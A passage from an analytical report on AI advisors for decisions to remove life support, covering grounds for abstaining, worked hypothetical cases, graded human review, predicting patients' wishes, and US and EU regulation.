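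Later studies of newer models mostly found similar results. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, removed the correct option from US licensing-exam questions and allowed five models to abstain. Gemini 2.5 Pro still chose an answer 55% of the time, GPT-5.4 64%, Grok 3 75%, DeepSeek R1 78% and Claude Opus 4.7 81%. A safety instruction cut the average rate of answering from about 70% to 48%. Grok 3's rate fell the most, but it then also did worse on questions that had a correct answer. Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, found that models rarely abstained even when the question was hidden.

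Handler and colleagues found that, in open-ended conversations, models answered too soon in 73–96% of vague cases with no obvious danger, but in only 5–36% of vague cases that sounded urgent. This is worrying for decisions about withdrawing life support, because the case of a comatose patient with steady blood pressure and a missing test may not sound urgent.

Models are better at abstaining when the gap in the evidence is obvious. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations* (2026) removed slices from two types of brain scan, and GPT-5.4 chose "unsure" for 73% of one type and 90% of the other, compared with 3% and 9% when the scans were complete. Training can also help. In *Auditable Clinical Timeline Reconstruction with Provenance-Aware Evidence Graphs* (2026), a small program trained to detect missing evidence abstained on 297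 of 300 clinical notes with evidence removed or masked, and answered 148 of 150 intact ones. Missing evidence is probably easier to detect when researchers have deleted it than when nobody ordered the test.

The newest models are cautious when a description contains a clear danger. *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* (2026), a benchmark from the software company Cortico Health Technologies, tested how well models identified which of 900 synthetic patients needed more than routine care. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra missed about 2% of the serious cases and flagged about 27% of the harmless ones. But the benchmark left out patients whose right answer couldn't be determined from the description, and those are the cases in which an advisor should abstain.

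### Six grounds for abstaining

The evidence above on extubation and prognosis supports six grounds for declining to recommend removal. A designer can write each as a check that runs before the program displays any recommendation to remove support.

| Ground | What the program checks | What ends the abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Sedatives or other drugs may be masking recovery | Drug, last dose, kidney and liver function | Enough time for the drug to clear |
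| Too little time has passed since the injury | Hours since the injury or cardiac arrest | The minimum wait, such as 72 hours after a cardiac arrest |
| A missing test could change the advice | Whether a good and a bad result would lead to different advice | The result |
| Indicators conflict | Signs that point in opposite directions | A repeat or a different kind of test |
| Earlier withdrawals shaped the outcomes in the records | How many similar patients continued treatment | Evidence from patients whose treatment continued |
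| Nobody knows what the patient would want | Advance directive and a recorded talk with the family | An answer, or confirmation that none is available |

An AI advisor shouldn't always decline to make a recommendation because a test is missing. *Non-Invariance in Nested Prediction Models under Selective Predictor Availability* (2026) points out that doctors measure lactate when they suspect poor circulation or sepsis, so a missing measurement may mean only that doctors didn't suspect either. The advisor can calculate its recommendation twice, once with a plausible good result and once with a bad one. If the recommendation is the same, the test isn't worth waiting for.

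The fifth ground can still apply when a model's measured accuracy is high. In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained several models on the Pittsburgh cardiac arrest records, for which experts had estimated the outcomes that couldn't be observed because the patients had died. Two of the models had almost the same AUC (0.882 and 0.884) in patients with known outcomes. For the other patients, the first model's estimates differed from the experts' average by 41 percentage points, and the second's by five.

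The second version, which had learned from the experts' opinions, gave much less accurate probabilities for the patients with known outcomes. Nobody can check which version was more accurate for the patients whose outcomes are unknown. A program could run both versions and abstain whenever their probabilities fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

The last reason to decline concerns the patient's values, so a better prognosis doesn't remove it. Mora-Delgado, Rivas Jiménez and Lojo-Cruz (2026), in *The PALLI-AI Framework*, warn against an "algorithmic surrogate", a program whose guess at a patient's wishes replaces their documented preferences or the person speaking for them. If the advisor has no evidence of the patient's wishes, it should report that instead of guessing.

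### Two patients

In a hypothetical case, a woman has been on a ventilator for six days with pneumonia. At nine in the morning she passes a breathing trial, and the program estimates a 96% chance that she will manage without the tube. However, she received midazolam until the night before and opens her eyes only when someone calls her name. Nobody has recorded how well she coughs or whether air leaks around the deflated cuff.

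The program abstains because the patient is sedated and her cough and leak tests are missing, even though 96% is above its threshold. It gives both reasons, requests the tests, and sets the next review for one o'clock. If she is awake by then, with a strong cough and a good leak, it recommends removing the tube. If her cough is weak, it recommends keeping the tube in, treating the mucus and testing again the next morning. Her wishes matter less here because everyone expects her to live, but staff should know whether she would accept having the tube put back.

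The second patient is a man who has been in a coma for 60 hours since a cardiac arrest. Staff stopped his propofol 14 hours ago, and his kidneys are failing. A blood test at 48 hours showed a high level of neuron-specific enolase, one of the guideline's signs of a poor outcome, but an early CT scan showed no damage. He hasn't had an MRI or the wrist-nerve test, and nobody has asked his wife what he would want. The program estimates that he has a 4% chance of recovery, based on records in which doctors withdrew support from most similar patients.

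All six grounds for declining apply. The program should withhold both its recommendation and the 4% figure, because staff could easily treat the number as advice. It should ask for both tests and a conversation with his wife, and set a review at 96 hours, when the propofol will have had 50 hours to clear. Treatment continues until that review.

Suppose that at 96 hours he still hasn't woken, the MRI shows widespread damage, and neither side of his brain responds to the wrist-nerve test. He now has three of the guideline's signs of a poor outcome. The program can report that none of the 202 comparable patients whose treatment continued had a good outcome, which is better evidence than its own estimate. Whether it recommends withdrawal then depends on what his wife says he would have accepted. If both tests are reassuring, his prognosis is indeterminate, like that of the patients in Lagebrant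 and colleagues' study who might have recovered. The program then recommends continuing treatment until a new date.

### Does a cautious advisor prolong treatment by default?

A critic could object that all these grounds keep the patient on life support. The invented figures support the objection, since with both bands the number of patients kept on life support needlessly rose from 290 to 474. If removal has to pass six checks and continuing has to pass none, the program is biased towards continuing, however good each check is.

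One reply is to make the band symmetric, so that the program abstains as readily from recommending continuation as from recommending removal. This makes its output more even-handed and stops it from endorsing treatment it can't justify. But it does little for the patient, who stays on the ventilator whether the program abstains or recommends continuation. Equal margins also don't work near a high threshold. With a threshold of 90%, a margin of ten points on either side gives a band from 80% to 100%, so the program would never recommend removal.

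A second reply is to set the band by rescue time. A program might rarely abstain on a small reduction in norepinephrine but abstain much more often on removing ECMO tubes. This cuts needless abstentions where a cautious attempt is the best test, as with a breathing trial or a skipped dialysis session. However, the harm assigned to premature removal already reflects how hard rescue would be, so widening the band for the same reason may count it twice. The rule also gives the widest band to withdrawal, where nobody plans a rescue. An unconscious patient with no prospect of recovery could then stay on a ventilator for weeks, which is the outcome the critic fears most.

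The third reply is to let abstentions expire. At the stated time, the program must recommend removal, recommend continuing, or abstain again for a reason that new evidence supports. If nobody has done the requested test, the case goes to a reviewer. An expired abstention should never count as a recommendation to remove support, since a patient could then die because staff on a busy night shift overlooked a test.

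Patients wait less when abstentions expire at a deadline. Under the 30–95% band, 464 of the 600 patients without a recommendation would have managed without the ventilator. If staff resolve a quarter of the open abstentions each day, the average abstention lasts four days, and those 464 patients spend a total of 1,856 needless days on ventilators. If deadlines lead staff to resolve three quarters each day, the average falls to a day and a third and the total to about 619 days.

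Abstentions that expire are the best of the three replies, because they address the default itself and work for both liberation and withdrawal. They also fit the reason for having a band, which is that better evidence may be on its way. The closest evidence comes from the Los Angeles study of time-limited trials, where stays became shorter without a clear change in deaths, but doctors and families set those dates without software. Deadlines would add work, and staff might simply renew each abstention without looking at the patient. Mora-Delgado and colleagues recommend that developers state whether a tool pushes towards comfort care or intervention. To check this, a hospital would need to record how often the program abstained, how long each abstention lasted and what happened to the patient.

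Some doubts will remain however long the program waits. Two weeks after a cardiac arrest, a patient may have had all the tests and still have an indeterminate prognosis, with no relative who knows what they would have wanted. If the program abstained for another three days, it would falsely suggest that an answer was coming. It should instead state that further waiting is unlikely to settle the question, give the range of plausible outcomes, and pass the decision to the people responsible for it.

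## Who should review a recommendation to remove support, and who decides?

Someone needs to take over the case when the program abstains and check its advice when it recommends removing life support. The amount of checking should depend on how much harm wrong advice could cause. If a small cut in norepinephrine required the same approval as withdrawing life support, either staff would spend hours approving harmless changes or a single tired doctor could approve a withdrawal by mistake.

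### A proposal for graded review

The table proposes a review for each kind of decision, based on the evidence in earlier sections. No hospital appears to have tested the whole proposal.

| Kind of removal | Examples | Who decides | What must be in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible step | Lowering ventilator support slightly; one small step down in norepinephrine | The program, within limits that a clinician has set | Continuous monitoring and automatic return to the last safe setting |
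| Liberation that only people can reverse | Extubation; ending dialysis for acute kidney injury; removing ECMO tubes | The responsible clinician | A written plan for restarting, with the staff and equipment available |
| Withdrawal with death expected | Removing a ventilator after severe brain injury; ending long-term dialysis | The patient or the person speaking for them, with a senior clinician | A prognosis from a doctor outside the team, a plan for comfort, and an ethics or legal route for disputes |

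Closed-loop ventilators already work roughly this way, since they can restore support themselves but leave removal of the tube to a clinician.

In the Seoul trial, three hourly cuts were enough to stop norepinephrine completely. A program allowed to make small cuts therefore also needs a limit on the total reduction, such as pausing the cuts at half the starting dose until a clinician has looked at the patient.

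The program also needs information about the team's aim in removing support before it can choose the level of review. If a team lowers a ventilator gradually so that a dying patient can die without distress, the steps look like weaning, but automatically restoring support would defeat the purpose. A harder case is a patient who may well breathe alone but has refused to have the tube put back. The team hopes the patient will survive, but a failed extubation would be fatal, so the patient needs a careful conversation and a second assessment of the odds beforehand.

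When a competent adult refuses treatment, the reviewer should check that the patient understands the consequences, that nobody is applying pressure, and that the team has offered treatment for pain or depression. The reviewer should not require an independent prognosis in this case. If an unconscious patient has no relatives or friends, an outside advocate or an ethics committee should take part even if the doctors all agree, because nobody else can object on the patient's behalf.

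### Second opinions and ethics consultation today

Most existing review processes start with a dispute. In 2015, five American and European critical-care societies issued a joint statement on families who ask for treatment that doctors think is inappropriate. It recommends expert help with the negotiation, a second medical opinion, review by a hospital committee, a chance to move the patient elsewhere, and notice of the right to appeal outside the hospital.

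That procedure wouldn't have helped Hans, the invented patient whose doctors and family agreed to withdraw support because of a prognosis that may have been wrong. When everyone believes the same mistaken prognosis, there is no dispute to prompt a second opinion. The proposal above would require one anyway. This has a precedent in British professional guidance, under which doctors should get a second opinion from a senior doctor outside the team before they stop tube feeding in a patient with a prolonged disorder of consciousness, even if the family agrees.

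A second doctor catches fewer mistakes after reading the first one's conclusion. Suppose a team is wrong about 100 patients, and an outside doctor working alone would catch 80 of the mistakes. If that doctor reads the team's view first and adopts it half the time, he or she catches only 40. The outside doctor should therefore examine the patient and the test results before seeing the program's estimate or the team's. Even then, both doctors can make the same mistake if they trained in hospitals where patients died after support was withdrawn, so no one learned which of them would have recovered.

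Ethics consultants mostly deal with disagreements about values. In a randomised trial of 551 patients at seven US hospitals, published in 2003, offering ethics consultation shortened intensive care by about a day and a half among patients who died in hospital, with no clear effect on the number of deaths. The pattern was similar in the Los Angeles study of time-limited trials. Consultation can help people agree, but an ethics committee isn't equipped to discover that an EEG reading was wrong.

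The legal process also varies by place. *Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process* (Thoral, de Metz and colleagues, 2026) explains that doctors in the Netherlands may withhold or withdraw treatment they consider futile, though guidelines advise meetings with colleagues and the family. In Ontario, doctors who want to stop life support need consent from the patient's surrogate, and can ask a tribunal to rule if they think the surrogate is ignoring the patient's wishes or interests. An advisor designed for one of these places would send families in the other to the wrong people.

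### What the advisor should hand over

A reviewer who receives only "remove, 96%" has to either repeat the whole assessment or trust the number. The table shows a fuller handover for the two hypothetical patients from the previous section. The woman with pneumonia is now awake and has a strong cough. The man has been in a coma for 96 hours, and his MRI and wrist-nerve test both suggest a poor outcome.

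| | Woman with pneumonia | Man after cardiac arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Aim of removal | Liberation; everyone expects her to live | Withdrawal; everyone expects him to die |
| If removal is wrong | About a 4% chance; the tube goes back, and she may need two more weeks of intensive care | No good outcomes among 202 comparable patients, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.5%; he loses a recovery |
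| If continuing is wrong | Very likely if she stays on the ventilator; another day with a risk of pneumonia and delirium | Treatment he may not have wanted, and possible survival with severe disability |
| Evidence against removal | She was on midazolam until last night | An early CT scan showed no damage |
| Missing data | Whether she would accept having the tube put back | His wife's account of what he would have accepted |
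| Warning signs afterwards | Fast, shallow breathing; falling oxygen; drowsiness | Signs of pain or breathlessness, which call for comfort drugs |
| When to restart | Low oxygen or exhaustion that a mask does not correct; the team names who will replace the tube | No restart planned; the team halts beforehand if he shows awareness or new evidence appears |

The aim comes first because it changes what the rest means. Falling oxygen is a reason to put the woman's tube back, but the team expects it in the man's case. If a program sent the same warning about both patients, staff might start an unwanted rescue or learn to ignore the warnings.

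The evidence against removal should come from the patient's record, not from a language model asked to argue against it. A language model can produce a plausible objection to almost anything, and a reviewer who has read several weak objections may skip a strong one. The two or three facts that most lowered the estimate would be enough. If the program finds none, it should report that too, because a prediction with no evidence against it may rest on very little data.

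The handover also has to be short, since the doctors in the London simulation paid little more attention to explanations when the advice was dangerous than when it was safe. A designer could put the aim, the two errors and the missing data on the first screen, and leave the rest one tap away.

### Recording a view before seeing the advice

Some workflows ask clinicians to write down their own judgement before the program shows its recommendation. This records what the clinician would have done alone, so a hospital can count how often the advice changed a decision and assess whether the change was for the better. It may also make clinicians think about the patient before they see the recommendation.

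Doctors who record their own view before seeing a recommendation can still be swayed by bad advice. In the London simulation, doctors chose a dose before every recommendation, and unsafe advice still influenced their second choice. Recording a view can also lead doctors to reject good advice, because people who have committed themselves in writing may defend their answer. If a program finds signs of recovery after a doctor has written that the patient won't wake, the doctor may resist the finding because of that statement as well as pessimism.

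The requirement to record a view beforehand is most useful for withdrawal. These decisions are rare and usually allow time, and the record is one of the few ways to learn whether a program is making doctors more pessimistic. Doctors could enter a range, such as "between 2% and 10%", and the evidence that would change it, so that moving towards the program's estimate doesn't feel like admitting a mistake. For extubation, a hospital could ask for a prior view only on a random sample of days to limit the extra work, and it needn't ask for one before a small change in a drug dose, where it would be pointless.

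### What review costs

A patient who is ready to come off a ventilator stays on it during each check. If a program finds a patient ready at 2 a.m. and the responsible doctor doesn't look at the advice until the 8 a.m. round, the patient spends six extra hours on the ventilator. That delay may be sensible if the night staff couldn't safely put the breathing tube back in, but it is needless if they could.

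Too many requests also cause alarm fatigue, in which staff who get many unimportant alerts start ignoring the important ones too. If a program made 30 small changes a day for each of 20 patients, and a clinician took 30 seconds to approve each change, the unit would spend five hours a day on 600 approvals. Most people would soon approve them without looking, and might then do the same with a request to remove a breathing tube. Letting reversible steps go ahead under monitoring, without approval, keeps requests rare enough for staff to notice them.

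Withdrawal review is slower but need not delay the decision by much. After a cardiac arrest, the team has to wait at least 72 hours for a reliable prognosis, so an outside doctor called on the second day could examine the patient during the wait. The delay is longer if the outside doctor objects to a sound decision. If 100 of 1,000 proposed withdrawals were mistaken, a reviewer who caught 80% of the mistakes and objected to 10% of the sound decisions would stop 80 wrongful withdrawals and delay 90 justified ones. Delaying those 90 by a day or two seems acceptable if the patients are deeply unconscious, but would be much harder to defend if they are awake and suffering.

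### What a prognosis leaves open

A perfect prognosis would give the chance of each outcome, but the decision to withdraw support also depends on how good or bad each outcome would be for this patient, which no brain scan can measure. In the Harvard Gazette's *It's inoperable cancer. Should AI make call about what happens next?*, Rebecca Brendel, who directs Harvard Medical School's Center for Bioethics, considers an AI that predicts a less than 5% chance of survival. She argues that we would see that prediction differently for the victim of a violent assault than for someone who has lived with a long illness and does not want more treatment.

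A new Dutch system shows that intensive care doctors also treat the patient's values as a separate reason. Thoral and colleagues asked doctors at two Amsterdam hospitals which facts matter when they decide whether to continue life support, and settled on twelve, including age, frailty, suffering, the expected damage to each organ after intensive care, and whether the patient would find future physical disability acceptable. The researchers then invited 75 doctors to decide, for each of 25 invented patients, whether to continue treatment, continue it for a one-week trial, or withdraw it. Of those invited, 26 intensive care specialists and ten fellows (doctors training in the specialty) finished.

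A statistical model turned the 900 choices into weights. To use the system, a doctor enters the twelve facts about a real patient and sees the percentage of colleagues who would be expected to choose each option. The model does this by adding up the weights to get one score for continuing and another for a trial, with withdrawal fixed at zero:

share choosing to continue = e^(continue score) ÷ (1 + e^(continue score) + e^(trial score))

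Consider an invented 70-year-old, slightly frail, who had more than five years to live before this illness. The patient isn't improving but has little suffering, and would probably leave intensive care within weeks with mild heart failure and moderate lung and neurological impairment. The published weights give these shares:

| Patient | Continue | One-week trial | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 70, future disability possibly acceptable | 56% | 35% | 9% |
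| Aged 70, future disability most likely unacceptable | 13% | 32% | 55% |
| Aged 85, future disability possibly acceptable | 28% | 43% | 29% |

The two 70-year-olds have the same prognosis, but the share of doctors choosing withdrawal rises from 9% to 55% because the patients differ in what they would accept. Raising the patient's age from 70 to 85 increases the share from 9% to 29%, although the expected impairments and the life expectancy before the illness stay the same. Some doctors may reasonably think an older body will recover less well than the description suggests. Others may be more willing to give up on old people. The model does not distinguish between these reasons, because it predicts what colleagues would choose and has no information about whether they are right.

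The prediction is also rough. By the paper's measure of fit, the model gives a typical choice in the experiment a probability of about 45%, compared with 33% for guessing among three options. Much of the remaining uncertainty probably comes from disagreement between doctors or from facts missing from the descriptions, which never named the invented patients' diseases. Specialists and fellows also weighed the facts differently, and fellows gave more weight to frailty, so what the screen presents as the view of "colleagues" depends on which doctors took part.

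Thoral and colleagues warn that the system may reinforce majority opinion. They show percentages instead of a recommendation partly for this reason, but a doctor who learns that only 9% of colleagues would continue support could easily take that as advice. They cite similar experiments in which the general public chose withdrawal more often than doctors and nurses did, and recommend testing the model with the public and patient groups.

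The system could still be useful for starting a discussion. If a doctor wants to withdraw support but the system predicts that 80% of colleagues would continue, the team has a reason to ask what this doctor has seen that the others haven't. The doctor might have a good reason, such as a diagnosis that the twelve facts omit. But a high percentage isn't evidence for the prognosis, because the doctor entered the expected impairments, and if those are too pessimistic, the percentages will be too.

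### Predicting what the patient would want

Software could also try to predict what the patient would choose. The simplest version would use surveys to estimate what people of the same age, sex and state of health usually want. A personalised version would also use the patient's own emails, messages or medical conversations.

A 2006 review that pooled 16 studies found that relatives and other surrogates predicted patients' treatment choices correctly about 68% of the time. Many surrogates also find the decision agonising, and some patients have nobody to ask. In early tests, simple rules based on what most people want were about as accurate as surrogates. The case for using a good predictor is that it might do no worse than surrogates and relieve some of their burden.

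But overall accuracy can hide the worst errors here, as it can with prognoses. Suppose that 75 of 100 unconscious patients would refuse further treatment and 25 would want it. A program that predicted refusal for everyone would be right 75% of the time but wrong about all 25 patients who wanted to live. Surrogates who were right 68% of the time in both groups would recognise 17 of those 25, but they would also continue treatment for 24 patients who would have refused it, which the program would not. Which is better depends on how we weigh the two kinds of error, so a developer should report accuracy separately for people who want treatment and people who don't.

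Researchers also have no perfect answer to test the prediction against. Studies usually ask healthy or moderately ill people to imagine a future state, and Furlan, Zamperetti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial intelligence in end-of-life decision-making processes* that these answers often differ from what people choose when the situation is real. Preferences also change over time. If a fifth of people changed their minds within a year, a program that perfectly reproduced last year's answers would be wrong about those people.

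Furlan and colleagues, writing for the ethics committee of the Italian intensive care society, reject the current form of a 2024 proposal to use AI for patients who left no directive. The AI would either search recordings of the patients' earlier conversations with doctors or build a "social portrait" from purchases and social media. The committee objects that people might speak less openly if they know a machine may later study their words, and that a transcript loses tone, pauses and facial expressions. It also warns that a program might discount the one conversation in which a patient finally made a clear request, because it differed from all the others. This last objection is serious for withdrawal, since the team needs to know about a late change of mind.

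Online behaviour is even weaker evidence. Somebody may join a group about assisted dying to support a friend, or to argue against the practice. The committee also asks whom doctors should believe if the program's description of the patient contradicts the family's account. A widow who hears that a program's output suggests her husband wanted to die may spend years doubting her memory of him.

Some of these objections also apply to relatives, who work from incomplete evidence too, and some of whom project their own wishes onto the patient. But doctors can question a relative. If a son says his mother would hate to live like this, they can ask when she told him and what she was talking about. A prediction based on similar people does not rest on any such conversation, and it puts unusual patients at the greatest risk.

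A better use of the same technology is to find what the patient wrote or told a doctor. A program could search twenty years of medical notes for any statement about ventilators or dialysis, then show the original words with their date and setting so that the family and doctors could judge what they meant. Searching existing notes avoids the pressure of recording every conversation, though it still needs privacy rules. If a hospital uses a statistical guess about the patient's wishes at all, it should show the guess only after the relatives have given their account. The guess should prompt further questions and should not count as consent. Brendel is more hopeful about using AI for prognosis than about using language models to infer what a patient would have wanted.

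### What neurocritical-care staff think

Clinicians who make these decisions seem interested in AI but wary of it. In September 2025, Coelho, O'Phelan and colleagues surveyed staff who treat severe brain injury and stroke. They presented the results in 2026 as *Providers' Perceptions of AI Integration in Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Treatment*. Of the 38 who answered, 39% were senior doctors and 39% were residents, who are still in training.

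| View | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| AI tools can help in discussions about withdrawal or goals of care | 65% |
| Benefit: less variation between decisions | 58% |
| Benefit: more accurate prognosis | 45% |
| Benefit: less human bias | 42% |
| Concern: over-reliance on AI | 87% |
| Concern: errors in existing data and publications | 76% |
| Concern: algorithmic bias | 61% |
| Concern: mistrust from families | 58% |

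With so few respondents, the 65% could easily be 50% or 80% among neurocritical-care staff in general, and people with strong views on AI may have been more likely to reply. The survey questions were also about possible tools, so the answers can't show how staff would behave with a real one.

More respondents expected AI to make decisions more uniform than expected it to improve the accuracy of prognoses. These benefits can conflict. If every hospital used a program with the same undetected bias toward predicting poor outcomes, decisions would vary less, but it would be harder to notice that some patients could have recovered, because no hospital would treat them long enough to find out. Respondents' concern about errors in existing data suggests that many see part of this danger. In their written answers, they most often discussed how AI predictions would affect conversations with families,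 and they stressed that AI should support the decision without determining it.

### US device guidance

In the United States, the main document is *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which explains when software for clinicians counts as a medical device. FDA staff Faruq and Deoras (2026) give its history in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*. The agency published the guidance on 6 January 2026, replacing guidance from 2022, and reissued it on 29 January. The guidance isn't binding, but it interprets a binding 2016 law.

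Software is exempt from device regulation only if it meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or continuous signals. It must work from ordinary medical information, such as a test result or a radiologist's report. It must support a health professional's decision without directing it. Finally, it must let the professional independently review the basis of a recommendation. The FDA considers such a review unlikely when a decision is urgent, partly because people rely more on automated advice under time pressure.

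Most tools for liberation are therefore devices. A program that adjusts norepinephrine analyses a continuous blood-pressure signal and acts within minutes, and an extubation score based on breath timing also uses a signal. EEG programs for coma are devices too. But an AI that advises on withdrawing life support could work from facts a doctor types in, present several options with the studies behind them, and leave days for the decision. On a plain reading of the criteria, it might avoid device regulation.

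The guidance thus classifies software mainly by its data and the urgency of the decision, with no separate test for whether a mistake is reversible. None of its examples concerns removing life support. The FDA would regulate the nearest example, a program that predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements to guide "immediate escalation of care". But it doesn't intend to enforce device rules for a program that estimates the risk of death 90 days and a year after a lung transplant, if doctors use it for planning. A program that estimated six-month survival after a cardiac arrest from typed-in facts would be rather like the transplant tool, although a family might end life support because of its estimate.

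Two uncertainties could bring software that recommends withdrawing life support back under regulation. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical. A program that gives a single recommendation also fails the third criterion, and the FDA will overlook this only if just one option is clinically appropriate. According to the National Law Review, the guidance doesn't explain how the agency will judge that. More than one option is usually appropriate in withdrawal decisions because the choice depends on the patient's wishes, so a program that displayed only "withdraw" would probably be regulated as a device.

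Software that makes recommendations to patients or relatives also meets the definition of a device, so an app sold to help families decide about a ventilator would count. It is less clear whether a general chatbot counts when a daughter asks it for advice, because the definition depends on what the maker intends the product to do.

The FDA recommends some of the handover described above for software whose makers want to keep it outside device regulation. The display should include relevant facts about the patient and flag missing or unexpected data, and the maker should describe how it built and tested the program. In this guidance, the FDA doesn't ask for warning signs to watch for after treatment stops, or for criteria for restarting it.

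### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its main requirements for medical software don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted on 8 July 2026, postponed them. The rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, including medical devices that need an outside body's approval, now apply from 2 August 2028. A system already on sale by then is covered only if its maker later changes the design significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030. These may include systems that public hospitals use.

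Makers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks throughout the product's life, use suitable training data, keep automatic logs, and state how accurate the system is and for whom. They must also design the system so that a person can understand its limits, watch for automation bias, and override or stop it. Hospitals that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

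These duties apply equally to advice to start, continue or remove support. The Act requires human oversight to match the risk and the context, which would justify stricter review for withdrawal, but it leaves the details to makers and users. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, it requires two people to separately confirm a result before anyone acts on it. It has no equivalent rule for ending life-sustaining treatment.

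Europe's Medical Device Regulation comes closer to a test of irreversibility. It puts software in its highest risk class if decisions based on the software could cause death or irreversible harm. Wrong advice to remove a ventilator or not to start one could do that, so the regulation treats both alike. A program that predicts only what a patient would want might fall outside the regulation because it neither diagnoses nor treats a disease, even though its mistakes could also be fatal.

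The AI Act's requirements may never apply to medical software in their current form. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* reports that in December 2025 the European Commission proposed a revision of the device rules under which medical AI would no longer have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements, though the Commission could add specific rules later. The July regulation made a similar change, but only for machinery. The European Parliament is due to vote on the revision in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

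### Who is responsible for a wrong recommendation

Neither set of rules settles who is to blame when a patient dies after bad advice. National courts would usually look first at the doctor who made the decision. Furlan and colleagues observe that doctors remain responsible even when they can't see how a program reached its conclusion, and call for explicit accountability so that responsibility doesn't shift to the program.

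It is fairer to hold each party responsible for what it controls. The maker controls the training data and the accuracy claims, so it should answer for counting deaths after withdrawal of support as confirmed poor outcomes. The hospital chooses the threshold, the wording on the screen and how many cases each doctor must review. If it gives a doctor 15 seconds per recommendation, it can't reasonably blame the doctor alone for missing an error. The doctor is responsible for examining the patient and acting on evident warning signs.

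A relative who speaks for the patient should be responsible only for reporting the patient's wishes honestly. Families often feel afterwards that they made the decision to let someone die. A doctor who shows a wife a 4% estimate and asks what she wants to do is asking her to make the medical judgement as well as to speak for her husband's values. She can say what he would have accepted, but the medical team has to take responsibility for the estimate.
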